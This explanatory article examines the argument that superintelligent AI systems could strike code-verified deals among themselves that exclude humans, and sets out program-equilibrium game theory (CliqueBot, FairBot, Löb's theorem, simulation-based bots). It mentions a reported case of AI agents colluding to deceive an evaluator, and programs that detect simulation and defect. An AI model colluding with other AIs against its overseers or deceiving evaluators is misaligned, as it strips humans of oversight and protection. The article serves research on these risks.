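# Would superintelligent AI systems cooperate by reading each other's code and leave humans out?

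## The argument and its premises

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, including planning and bargaining. Writers on AI risk disagree about what would happen if several of these systems existed at once, each with its own goals. Some expect the systems to restrain one another, roughly as rival states do, and expect this to make humans safer. Others, most famously Eliezer Yudkowsky, expect the systems to make a deal that humans can neither verify nor join. They reason that an AI system, before acting, might be able to read the program that will determine another system's action, which nobody can do with a human mind. A system capable of this source-code inspection could know in advance whether its partner will keep a promise.

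### The hope for a balance

*Gaming the Future*, a book from the Foresight Institute, presents one version of the optimistic view. Bayesian Investor's *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), a blog post that mostly responds to the book, describes the hope that a variety of AIs would reproduce the checks and balances that the US Constitution created. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a human's.) The idea is appealing because an AI system that tried to seize power would threaten the plans of all the others, giving them their own reasons to stop it, whether or not they cared about people.

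In a more active version, humans do the balancing. *A Common Sense Case for Mutually Misaligned AGIs Allying* describes this version in order to argue against it. In its scenario, either no AI company has a clear lead or a leading company deliberately builds several AGIs. Nobody has established whether these systems share their makers' goals, and they will soon be too capable for humans to oversee easily. One suggestion is to play them off against each other, because if their goals differ from ours, those goals probably differ from each other too.

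Both versions assume that different goals would keep the systems from cooperating. But different goals can lead two parties to bargain as well as fight. Buyers and sellers, for example, trade because they want different things. Both versions therefore need a further argument to show which the systems would do.

### Item 34 of "AGI Ruin"

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", a numbered list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Item 34 is a single sentence in the edition on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In the first half, he says that humans cannot take part in coordination schemes between superintelligences, "e.g., because humans can't reason reliably about the code of superintelligences". The "e.g." leaves room for other reasons, which he does not list there. In the second half, he imagines a world with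 humanity and twenty superintelligences that have different utility functions (numerical rankings of outcomes by how much a system wants them). He writes that this world has a natural and obvious equilibrium in which "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity". In item 35, he adds that such systems could behave as a single agent.

Bayesian Investor warns that AGIs might live up to the optimists' ideal of voluntary cooperation with checks and balances among themselves, while acting as an unchecked government towards humans. The constitutional picture could then accurately describe how AI systems treat each other and still offer people nothing, because checks and balances protect the parties that can use them.

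Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, went through Yudkowsky's list item by item and agreed with this one. He dismissed as nonsense the idea that AGIs would want a proper rule of law, or that humans could usefully be part of their deals. But he said that he agreed because he already held the view, and that the statement would not convince a reader who was neither convinced already nor inclined to be. He thought this item, unlike many others, should probably have been longer. In *Michael Thiessen's Shortform*, Thiessen similarly finds the reply "AIs will coordinate with each other but not us" probably true but not very persuasive. He prefers a different argument against relying on many competing AIs, which is that attack is easier than defence. An AI guarding a house cannot simply wait for another AI to cut the power. To be sure of stopping the attack, it would have to watch and control a hugely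 disproportionate part of the world. This problem arises even if the AIs make no deals with each other.

One reader asked Mowshowitz what had convinced him, and suspected an unstated assumption about how fast AI would improve. If progress is slow, the reader suggested, AI systems will develop under human laws and norms, and by the time they are superintelligent they will have established habits of cooperation that include humans. Another participant replied that years of good behaviour would guarantee very little, because systems too weak to win a conflict have strong reason to obey the law, and once they are strong enough they can negotiate a new legal order among themselves that excludes humans. The reader answered that bodies of law are hard to change even when individual parties want to change them. Neither side offered much evidence, but their exchange raises a question that item 34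 leaves open, which is how hard it would be for the systems to leave an order that includes humans for one that does not.

### Two arguments that are easily confused with it

AI systems might also cooperate because they want the same thing. xuenay (2016) describes several AIs pursuing shared goals and thinks this is most likely if one actor creates them all. They would not each need to be superintelligent, since a superhuman ability to coordinate and to put the group above any one member might be enough. A recent case looks something like this. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that AI agents in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incidents worked together to trick an evaluator, and that some ended their own runs to get information for others.

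Systems that share a goal don't need to bind each other, because none of them gains by betraying the rest. The two worries therefore call for different remedies. If the danger is shared goals, having AI systems from different makers with different aims helps. It doesn't help against Yudkowsky's argument, because he assumes that the systems have different aims.

The other argument concerns a single system that takes over alone. *The Polarity Problem*, by Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, calls an outcome unipolar if one superintelligence shapes the future and multipolar if several do. A unipolar outcome is more likely if the first power-seeking system gains strength quickly compared with the time before the second one appears. The first system would then have no equals to bargain with and no need to check their code. Item 34 is about the case where several systems have reached comparable strength,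 which optimists about balance are counting on. The distinction between the two outcomes is not perfectly sharp. xuenay asks how one would tell several AIs that share information very closely from one AI with many subunits, and the same question would apply to AIs bound by a firm enough deal.

### Why a promise is not enough

Game theorists usually explain the obstacle to such a deal with the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this two-player game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Duclaux and colleagues use the following payoffs, with player A's listed first in each cell.

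| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. A therefore gets one point more by defecting, whatever B does. The table is symmetric and B reasons the same way, so both defect and get 0, although each could have had 2 if both had cooperated.

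Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, which is a combination of choices such that no player can do better by changing only their own. A player who cooperates can gain a point by switching to defection, whatever the other player does, so no combination that includes cooperation is an equilibrium. If both players defect, one who switches alone drops from 0 to −1.

If the players talk first and each promises to cooperate, the payoffs stay the same. A still gets 3 by breaking its promise and 2 by keeping it. B knows this, so it has no reason to rely on A's promise. The commitment problem is that a promise is not credible if the promiser will gain by breaking it. This problem can arise without malice or misunderstanding, even when both players sincerely wish they could bind themselves.

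People can get around this through courts or repeated dealings. If a court takes 2 points from anyone who defects, defection scores 1 against a cooperator and −2 against another defector, while cooperation scores 2 and −1, so cooperating is better in both cases. For repeated dealings, suppose the same two players keep meeting, with probability *p* of a further round each time, and neither ever cooperates again after one defection. A player who keeps cooperating expects 2/(1 − *p*) points in total, while one who defects gets 3 once and nothing afterwards. Cooperating therefore does at least as well whenever *p* is one third or more.

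Neither remedy is likely to work for superintelligences. A court has to be stronger than the parties before it, and there may be nothing stronger than twenty superintelligences. Repetition deters betrayal only if the victim can retaliate later, so it would not deter a betrayal that destroys the victim. A bargain is also harder to sustain when one side expects to be much stronger next year, because that side can expect to want different terms by then.

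Source-code inspection would offer another way out. If B can read the program that will choose A's action, B can adopt a conditional commitment, a binding rule of the form "I cooperate if I can verify that you will". A can then no longer collect the 3 points for betrayal, because B would detect a program that betrays and defect against it, leaving A with 0 or less. Mutual cooperation can then be stable without a court or a second round, and researchers have worked out results for programs that read each other in this way. A human facing a superintelligence does not have this option as long as the human cannot read its code. The superintelligence cannot inspect the human in this way either, because the human has no code to read.

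### The five premises

Item 34 leaves most of its steps unstated. Written out in full, the argument needs five premises.

1. The systems gain more from a deal among themselves than from conflict with one another or from siding with humans.
2. They can verify each other's decision procedures well enough to commit.
3. Humans can neither do this nor have it done for them.
4. That ability decides who is party to the deal.
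5. Those outside the deal lose what they have.

Premises 1 and 2 produce a deal, 3 and 4 keep humans out of it, and 5 makes their absence a disaster.

Premise 1 compares a deal between AI systems with two alternatives, fighting each other and siding with humans. The argument for a deal over a fight is that fighting is wasteful. If two equally strong systems would destroy 20 of the 100 units they are fighting over, each can expect about 40 from the fight, so any split that gives each more than 40 is better for both. Some people still expect a battle to the finish because they think only one goal can win in the end. If they are right, premise 1 is false, but the battle would still endanger people living in the middle of it. Whether a deal is also better than siding with humans depends on what humans can offer. Early on they might have a lot to offer, since they run the power plants and chip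 factories. If AI systems could own property and make contracts, trade with people might also be worth more to them than a war. It is much less clear whether either reason would still hold once the systems could run everything themselves.

In premise 2, a decision procedure is the process by which an agent turns what it knows into an action, whether or not anyone has written it down as readable code. This matters because today's AI systems consist mostly of model weights, which are very large arrays of numbers produced by training rather than written by hand. Having these numbers is not enough to know what the system will do. "Well enough" means that the systems have enough confidence about one another to make the deal worth the risk, even if they are not certain.

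Yudkowsky's reason is that humans cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code, but this supports only half of premise 3. Humans might still use an AI representative, a system that bargains or makes commitments on their behalf, to read the code for them. The argument also needs a reason why this would fail. One obvious possibility is that people would first have to know that the representative was on their side, which again requires knowing what an AI system will do.

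Item 34 covers premise 4 most briefly. Humans' inability to verify code leaves them out only if verification is what decides, in practice, who counts as a party to an agreement. In the exchange about Mowshowitz's remark, a defender of the argument described a pact that meets this condition by construction, in which an AGI binds itself never to use a decisive weapon against any agent that can inspect its code and has verifiably bound itself in the same way. Other AGIs may qualify, but humans fail both requirements. However, the same person also described a pact in which similarly capable systems side with one another against weaker ones, and membership in that pact depends more on strength than on verification.

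An analogy from a comment on *A Common Sense Argument for Mutually Misaligned AGIs* has the same ambiguity. The leader of a developing country tries to play two rival industrial nations off against each other. The rivals communicate better with each other than with the leader, see through the scheme and outmanoeuvre him. The story is plausible, but the two nations are also far stronger than the country they have come to exploit, so we can't tell whether mutual understanding or power alone shut the leader out.

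Premise 5 rests partly on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will want many of the same means, especially resources. In an example from MIRI's edition of the list, an AI that wants only paperclips does not hate anyone, but it could make paperclips from the atoms in human bodies, so sparing people would leave it with fewer paperclips. *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, applies this idea to a society of AI systems with its own property rights and laws. It argues that humans would not be capable enough to be worth including in trade or treaties. People did not respect the property rights of dodos or, until fairly recently, those of other human cultures. The page does allow for exceptions, such as the limited protection that human law gives pets and ecosystems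 because people happen to value them. By that reasoning, humans left out of a deal between AI systems might keep something if one of those systems valued them, which would depend on the goals the systems turn out to have.

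## Program equilibrium: programs that cooperate by reading each other

Premise 2 is that AI systems could verify each other's decision procedures well enough to commit to a deal. Game theorists have studied an idealised version of this since the 1980s. In their model, each player hands over its complete program before anyone acts, so the model can be used to work out what a program should do with the code it reads, but not whether real systems could read each other. Deciding what to do is hard because each program's action depends on the other's. The simplest solutions either work only between exact copies or never finish running.

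### The program game

In a program game, each player of an ordinary game such as the Prisoner's Dilemma submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program receives the other program as input and outputs an action, and the players get the payoffs the original game assigns to those actions.

Duclaux and colleagues write Σ for the set of programs that the players may submit, and run(π‖π′) for the action that program π outputs when it reads program π′. If player 1 submits π₁ and player 2 submits π₂, player 1's payoff is

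U₁(π₁, π₂) = u₁(run(π₁‖π₂), run(π₂‖π₁)),

where u₁ is player 1's payoff in the original game. Player 2's payoff has the same form. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs such that neither player can get a higher payoff by replacing only their own. It is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, but the resulting actions need not be a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

The reason is that A can change its action only by submitting a different program, which B's program reads and may answer by defecting.

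These definitions rest on strong assumptions. The program B reads must be the one that chooses A's action, and A must not be able to swap it afterwards. Every program in Σ must also finish running on every other, since a program that runs forever never acts. Duclaux and colleagues relax the assumption of perfect reading in a second model, where programs have only partial information about each other.

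Reading code makes cooperation possible in the Prisoner's Dilemma but doesn't guarantee it, because mutual defection is also an equilibrium. Σ includes programs that ignore their input, such as "always defect". If both players submit that program, neither gains by switching, because the other will defect against any program.

### CliqueBot

McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988 each described a program that cooperates in this setting without being cheated, as Barasz, Christiano and colleagues recount in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Moshe Tennenholtz arrived at the same program in 2004, coined the term "program equilibrium", and proved a general theorem about it. In the 1980s Ken Binmore also imagined players who exchange encodings of their programs before a game, but he considered cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma irrational.

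Howard was discussing an older argument for cooperating, which Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality. If two rational players are in the same situation, they will reason alike and make the same choice, so each should pick the action that is better when both pick it. The argument is controversial, partly because it is hard to know how similar another person's reasoning is to one's own, but a program can check this by reading the other program's code.

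The program that McAfee, Howard and Tennenholtz found is now usually called CliqueBot. It compares the opponent's text with its own, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. A program can refer to its own text without containing an endless series of copies of itself, because it can store a template and instructions for rebuilding the whole text from that template. Howard wrote a working example in BASIC. According to *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2013), the program printed "Same Program" when its input was a copy of itself and "Different Program" otherwise.

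Suppose A submits CliqueBot. With the payoffs used earlier (2 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, 3 for a lone defector and −1 for a lone cooperator), B has these options:

| B submits | A's CliqueBot | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| an exact copy of CliqueBot | cooperates | 2 |
| a different program that defects against CliqueBot | defects | 0 |
| a different program that cooperates with CliqueBot | defects | −1 |

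The table covers every program B could write. If A submits CliqueBot, B does best by submitting it too, and vice versa. Two CliqueBots are therefore a program equilibrium in which both players cooperate. Neither player can get the 3 points for betrayal, because a program that defects against CliqueBot is not a copy of it, so CliqueBot defects as well.

The table's last row shows the weakness. A program can be willing to cooperate and still face defection because its text is different. Howard had already noticed that a few extra spaces were enough to cause this. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, gives the example of an added comment, which doesn't change what a program does. If one player writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if the programs are different, defect, otherwise cooperate",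 they have had the same idea, but their programs defect and both players get 0. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to an all-out war between incompatible cliques.

A programmer could add a list of other acceptable texts, but somebody would have to decide in advance which ones to include. Comparing what the programs do instead of their text would be better, but van der Hoek and colleagues point out that no general method can decide whether two arbitrary programs always behave alike. Looking for friendly-seeming pieces of text is worse than either. Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist who works on cooperation between AI systems, describes an early tournament of code-reading programs in Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026). Many entrants checked whether the opponent's code contained particular words, and as he remembers it, the winner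 included those words and defected anyway.

CliqueBot is more useful if the players can talk first, because they can then agree on a text and both submit it. Designers who work separately, perhaps years apart, can't do this. Matching texts are also less realistic when the programs have to do more than play one simple game.

### The folk theorem

Tennenholtz showed that the same trick can support many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. His result is a folk theorem, which is what game theorists call a theorem that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) state that a set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if it is feasible and individually rational.

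Payoffs are feasible if some combination of strategies, which may randomise between actions, produces them. Payoffs are individually rational if every player gets at least their minimax value, which is the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the worst B can do to A is defect. A's best response is to defect too, which gives A 0. The same is true for B, so each player's minimax value is 0.

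In our payoff table, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 3. If A cooperates with probability *p* and B with probability *q*, A expects 3*q* − *p* and B expects 3*p* − *q*. In the interview, Oesterheld gives the example of a deal in which one player always cooperates and the other does so only 60% of the time. With our payoffs, if A is the one who always cooperates, A gets 0.8 and B gets 2.4. Both numbers are above 0, so this lopsided deal can be an equilibrium. B could lower *q* to one third, which would give A exactly 0 and B about 2.67. If *q* were any lower, A would do better to submit a program that always defects.

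The threat of punishment enforces each of these deals. Both players submit a program that checks whether the opponent's program is the agreed one. If so, it plays its part in the deal, and otherwise it plays a strategy that limits the opponent to their minimax value. In the 60% deal, A might like to cooperate less often, but any change to A's program makes B's program defect every time, so A gets at most 0 instead of 0.8.

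In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this punishment doesn't leave the punisher worse off, since defecting is the better action anyway. In other games, punishing can also hurt the punisher, as when a program destroys a resource that both sides want. People often doubt such threats, because someone who has already been betrayed may see no point in making things worse for themselves. But a program can't be changed once it is submitted, and the opponent can read in its code that it will carry out the punishment, so in equilibrium the punishment is never needed.

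Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, explains that Tennenholtz's programs are "loop-free", which guarantees that they finish, and that his theorem covers only players who randomise separately. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010), in *A commitment folk theorem*, proved a result for two-player games that also covers correlated play, where the players coordinate their random choices. Suppose two people with different favourites want to meet at one of two cafés. Each gets 2 points for meeting at their own favourite, 1 for meeting at the other's and 0 if they miss each other. If they choose the café by a shared coin toss, each averages 1.5. If they toss separate coins, they miss each other half the time and average 0.75, and no other way of randomising separately would give both of them 1.5.

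Kalai and colleagues study conditional commitments in general, not just computer programs. They show that a single commitment game with simple devices can produce every feasible and individually rational payoff of the underlying two-player game. The commitments are voluntary, meaning each player can still play the original game without one. They conclude that the potential of such commitments is "essentially unlimited".

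Repeated games also have a folk theorem, but it requires patient players who expect to meet again. The theorem for programs requires only one meeting, but it permits so many outcomes that it predicts very little. Full cooperation, the 60% deal and mutual defection are all equilibria, and the players still have to settle on one. Tennenholtz's construction also compares texts, so it breaks as easily as CliqueBot does.

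### FairBot and the problem of circular reasoning

A more robust program would respond to what the opponent does, regardless of how its code is written. It could run the opponent's program and copy the result, but if both programs do this, each runs the other in an endless loop and neither produces an answer.

Barasz, Yudkowsky and four coauthors use proofs instead. Their program FairBot cooperates if Peano Arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot, and otherwise defects. Peano Arithmetic is a standard set of axioms about whole numbers, and it can express claims about programs and proofs because one can encode both as numbers.

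Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot cooperates only when it has a proof in Peano Arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate, so it is unexploitable as long as Peano Arithmetic is sound, meaning that everything provable in it is true.

FairBot's behaviour against simple opponents is easy to work out. It cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates, because CooperateBot's program is so short that a proof of its cooperation is easy to find. DefectBot always defects, so no proof of its cooperation exists and FairBot defects.

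Two FairBots cooperate with each other, but this result is not obvious. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does. Mutual cooperation seems consistent, since there might then be a proof of it, but so does mutual defection, since both defect if neither finds a proof. Many people expect defection because neither program seems able to make the first move. Critch reports that he got the answer wrong at first, as did all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked without giving hints.

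### How Löb's theorem breaks the circle

The explanation is a result in logic from 1955. Let S be a formal system, such as Peano Arithmetic, that can reason about its own proofs. For any sentence P, write □P for the sentence "S has a proof of P". Löb's theorem is:

If S proves □P → P, then S proves P.

The theorem implies that a consistent S can't prove the condition □P → P, "if P is provable, then P is true", for every sentence P. Critch uses the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture related to prime numbers, to show why this is surprising. The claim that the hypothesis is true if it is provable seems safe even to someone who doesn't know whether the hypothesis is true. But if S could prove that claim, S could also prove the hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis were false.

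The proof of the theorem uses a self-referential sentence. For any P, logicians can construct a sentence L that S proves equivalent to □L → P, or "if L is provable, then P". Now suppose that S proves □P → P.

1. If S has a proof of L, it also has a proof of □L → P, since the two are equivalent. It has a proof of □L as well, because it can check the proof of L. Combining these gives a proof of P. S can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □L → □P.
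2. S proves □P → P by assumption. Together with step 1, this gives □L → P.
3. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so S proves L.
4. Since S proves L, it also proves □L. From this and □L → P, it proves P.

To apply the theorem, suppose two people have each written a FairBot separately. Let A be the sentence "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B the sentence "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". Barasz and colleagues give the following argument, and every step can be carried out in Peano Arithmetic.

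1. FairBot 2 cooperates if there is a proof that FairBot 1 does, so □A → B. In the same way, □B → A.
2. If A and B are both provable, then both are true.
3. A proof of "A and B" supplies a proof of A and a proof of B. So if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true.
4. This is the condition □P → P, with "A and B" as P. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic proves "A and B".

Since a proof exists, both programs' searches succeed and both cooperate. A single finite proof covers both programs, so neither needs to reason endlessly about the other's reasoning. Vladimir Slepnev first found this result, in an unpublished draft.

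In Filan's interview, Oesterheld describes a related program that doesn't rely on Löb's theorem. It searches for a proof of the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates" and cooperates if it finds one. Against a copy of itself, the proof is trivial because both halves of the statement mean the same thing. If the opponent's code has different spacing or an equivalent rule in a different order, the statement is still fairly easy to prove.

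Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages or use different formal systems, provided those systems share enough basic arithmetic for the argument above. They are also a program equilibrium, as are two copies of any unexploitable program that cooperates with itself. A player can get more than 2 points only by defecting while the other cooperates, and an unexploitable program never allows this, so neither player can gain by switching to another program.

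### PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, although it could get 3 points instead of 2 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious flaw and designed PrudentBot to correct it. PrudentBot cooperates if Peano Arithmetic proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot, and a slightly stronger system proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot. Otherwise it defects.

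The second condition tests whether the opponent's cooperation is conditional. CooperateBot fails because it cooperates even with DefectBot, while FairBot passes. In the table, C means cooperate and D means defect. The action and payoff of the program on the left come first.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | C, C (2, 2) | D, D (0, 0) | C, C (2, 2) | C, C (2, 2) |
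| PrudentBot | D, C (3, −1) | D, D (0, 0) | C, C (2, 2) | C, C (2, 2) |

PrudentBot needs the stronger system, Peano Arithmetic plus an axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because Peano Arithmetic contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Peano Arithmetic can easily prove that DefectBot defects, but to rule out a proof of the opposite, it would also have to prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, no consistent system of this kind can do that. If PrudentBot used only Peano Arithmetic for both tests, it would no longer cooperate even with itself.

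PrudentBot's extra point comes entirely from defecting against a program that would have cooperated regardless, which raises the question of whether humans would look like CooperateBot to an AI system. Even among programs, defecting against an unconditional cooperator isn't obviously wise. Oesterheld imagines an opponent who chooses at random from a series of programs. The first always cooperates, the second cooperates only with programs that cooperate with the first, the third only with programs that cooperate with the second, and so on. A player who would exploit the first program loses out whenever the opponent happens to choose the second. Filan objects that most things in the world are not agents, and that it would be strange to cooperate with a water bottle in case somebody is testing how you treat water bottles. Whether exploiting an unconditional cooperator is wise therefore depends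 on who is likely to have written it and why.

### DupocBot: searching with a limit

FairBot could not run on a real computer because its search for a proof has no limit. Against DefectBot, it would search forever without finding one. Barasz and colleagues noted that a limited search would work if the limit was large enough, and Critch worked out the details.

His version, FairBot*ₖ*, looks through all proofs of up to *k* characters. If one of them shows that the opponent cooperates, it cooperates. Otherwise, it defects. Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell later called it DupocBot, for "defect unless proof of cooperation". The limit guarantees that the program finishes, but it brings back the worry about circular reasoning. If DupocBot had to prove that its opponent proves that DupocBot proves something, and so on, no proof of limited length could be enough.

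Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let *p*(*k*) be a statement about a number *k*. Suppose S proves that, for every *k*, if *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters, then *p*(*k*) is true. If *f* grows quickly enough, S proves *p*(*k*) for every *k* above some threshold. When *p*(*k*) is the statement that DupocBot with limit *k* cooperates with its copy, the theorem implies that the copies cooperate if *k* is large enough. If *k* is too small for them to complete any useful proof, both defect.

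A proof about a large limit need not be very long. Critch's system writes numbers in binary, so the limit 10¹⁰⁰ takes only 333 digits to write. As *k* grows, the space available for the proof grows far faster than the length of the number the proof has to mention.

The two programs can have different limits and different code. Critch's theorem covers any two "fair" programs, meaning that each cooperates whenever it finds a proof, within its limit, that the other will cooperate. The limit has to allow longer proofs when the opponent's program is longer. If both limits are large enough, both programs cooperate.

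Duclaux and colleagues showed that giving the opponent the benefit of the doubt can prevent cooperation. Their example is CupodBot, short for "cooperate unless proof of defection", which is DupocBot with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped. Swapping these words everywhere in a program and in the proofs it searches for swaps the program's behaviour but leaves the length of every proof unchanged. Two DupocBots with a large enough limit find a proof that they cooperate, so two CupodBots with the same limit find a proof that they defect. When DupocBot plays CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit, so DupocBot gets 3 points and CupodBot gets −1. The outcome of this match had been an open problem.

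Duclaux and colleagues also checked their results in Lean, software that verifies mathematical proofs, and in doing so refuted one of the examples in the paper by Critch, Dennis and Russell. Such errors are easy to make in handwritten proofs, because every claim about one program contains a claim about what another program can prove.

All these programs work only if the proof system is sound, and a proof about the opponent's behaviour exists and is short enough to find. The second condition is very hard to meet. If a proof can use 50 different symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ possible strings of only 100 characters, so nobody could search them all. A cleverer search would help with simple programs, but Cooper and colleagues warn that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything useful about a large neural network's output. Lin, Zhu and colleagues try to avoid this problem in *Policy-Conditioned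 Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) by having agents act through ordinary source code, which a language model reads and interprets. The model's interpretation is only approximate, so this approach doesn't give the certainty of a proof.

Filan thinks of the formal proofs as stand-ins for well-founded beliefs that agents might have about each other. He hopes something like Löb's theorem holds for such beliefs, but says he doesn't know whether it does. The answer matters a great deal for applying these results to superintelligences, which would probably rely on strong evidence about one another more often than on complete proofs.

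### Simulation with a small chance of stopping

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, returns to the idea of running the opponent's program and fixes the endless loop with a small change. His program, the ε-grounded FairBot, has a small probability ε (epsilon) of cooperating without looking at the opponent. Otherwise it runs the opponent's program, with its own code as input, and copies the resulting action.

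Suppose both players submit this program with ε = 0.05. A's program has a 5% chance of cooperating immediately and a 95% chance of running B's. The simulated copy of B's program also has a 5% chance of cooperating immediately, and otherwise runs A's, and so on. Eventually one of the programs cooperates without running another. Each program above it copies the action of the program it ran, so both real players cooperate with probability 1, even though ε is small.

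The probability of exactly *n* nested simulations is (1 − ε)ⁿε, and the expected number is (1 − ε)/ε. For ε = 0.05, the expected number is 19, and the probability of 100 or more is about 0.6%.

The price of stopping the loop is that the program is no longer completely unexploitable. If B's program always defects, A's program still cooperates 5% of the time. B then gets an average of 3 × 0.05 = 0.15 points and A gets −0.05. This doesn't make defecting worthwhile, since B would get 2 by cooperating. More generally, if B's program cooperates with probability *q*, A's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*q*, and B expects

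3(ε + (1 − ε)*q*) − *q* = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)*q*.

B's expected payoff rises with *q* whenever ε is less than two thirds, so full cooperation is B's best response. A smaller ε reduces a defector's payoff but lengthens the chain of simulations. With ε = 0.01, a defector gets 0.03 points, but cooperation takes 99 simulations on average.

Filan finds this rather wasteful, because two such programs can simulate each other for a long time and gain nothing from it. Oesterheld replies that a program could recognise the pattern and, instead of running every simulation, draw the chain's length at random and work out the result.

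Oesterheld compares his program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The ε chance corresponds to the first round, and each simulation corresponds to a later one. Other repeated-game strategies can be turned into programs in the same way if they depend only on the opponent's last move. Like tit for tat, the program cooperates with anyone who always cooperates. To defect against such opponents, as PrudentBot does, it would also have to simulate how the opponent treats a defector, and running two simulations at every step soon produces too many to manage.

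An important advantage of simulation over proof is that A only needs to run B's program, not understand it, so the method can be used even on a large neural network. However, A has to reproduce everything that will affect B's real decision. The method also fails if B's program can detect whether it is being simulated, because it could then cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game. This can't happen in the formal model, since the program receives the same kind of input in both cases.

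In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022), Oesterheld showed that an ε-grounded FairBot and a FairBot that relies on proofs cooperate with each other, and that the pair is an equilibrium. In the simplest case, the proof-based program cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". This is easy to prove about an ε-grounded FairBot, which either cooperates outright or copies what the first program does. The first program therefore cooperates, and so does the ε-grounded FairBot. Because two designers don't need to choose the same method, this kind of cooperation depends much less on luck than cooperation between CliqueBots does.

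### More than two players

Yudkowsky's scenario has twenty superintelligences, but most of these results are about two players. Simulation in particular becomes much harder with more players. In a three-player game with ε = 0.05, a program that simulates both of the others starts two new simulations with probability 0.95. Each simulation therefore leads to 1.9 more on average, and the total can grow without end. With twenty players, each simulation would lead to about 18 more.

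Simulating one randomly chosen opponent avoids this growth but can leave a program unable to tell who defected first. Cooper and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players 2 and 3 can each either give everyone 3 points or take 8 for themselves. Player 1 can only move 3 points from one of them to the other, or do nothing. If players 2 and 3 both share and player 1 does nothing, everyone gets 6. To make it unprofitable for player 2 to take the 8, player 3 has to stop sharing and player 1 has to take points from player 2, which leaves player 2 with 5. But if player 1 simulates only player 2 and sees it take the 8, player 1 can't tell whether player 2 defected first or is punishing player 3 for doing so.

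Their solution gives the programs a shared source of random numbers. Each program uses these numbers to determine how many rounds of an imaginary repeated game have already taken place, then simulates all the players in those earlier rounds. The process has to end because every simulation is set in an earlier round than the program running it. Each program also has the whole history, so it can identify who defected first. This method can support any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than their minimax value, for any number of players.

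Without shared random numbers, some of these outcomes are still possible, including full cooperation in the three-player example. But Cooper and colleagues proved that without them, no simulation method of the kind they study can achieve every outcome in Tennenholtz's folk theorem. AI systems that wanted the full range of deals by this route would therefore need both access to each other's code and a source of random numbers that all of them could read and none could manipulate.

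## The deals superintelligences are said to reach

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, programs choose only between cooperating and defecting. Superintelligences dividing up the world's resources would have far more to settle, including who gets what and how to stop a stronger party from taking back its concessions later. Writers who expect such deals mostly imagine one of two arrangements. The systems might hand everything over to a new system that serves all their goals, or they might stay separate and rely on predicting whether the others will keep their word.

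### Trading or merging

In *trade or merge?*, a mailing list message, Wei Dai (2008) compared two ways for companies to work together. If they trade, they have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss good opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these problems but creates agency costs, the losses that arise when people inside an organisation pursue their own interests instead of the organisation's. These losses continue for as long as the company exists. Dai thought AI systems would face the same choice but would find merging much more attractive, because they could build a third AI with exactly the goals the merged organisation should have.

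This third AI is a joint successor, a new system that several systems build together, check together and hand their resources to. Building one is a way to carry out a merger, an agreement by which AI systems replace their separate goals with one compromise goal. In Dai's proposal the compromise is a weighted average of the original utility functions. If A's function is U_A and B's is U_B, the successor maximises

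U = *w*U_A + (1 − *w*)U_B,

where *w* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much A's goal counts.

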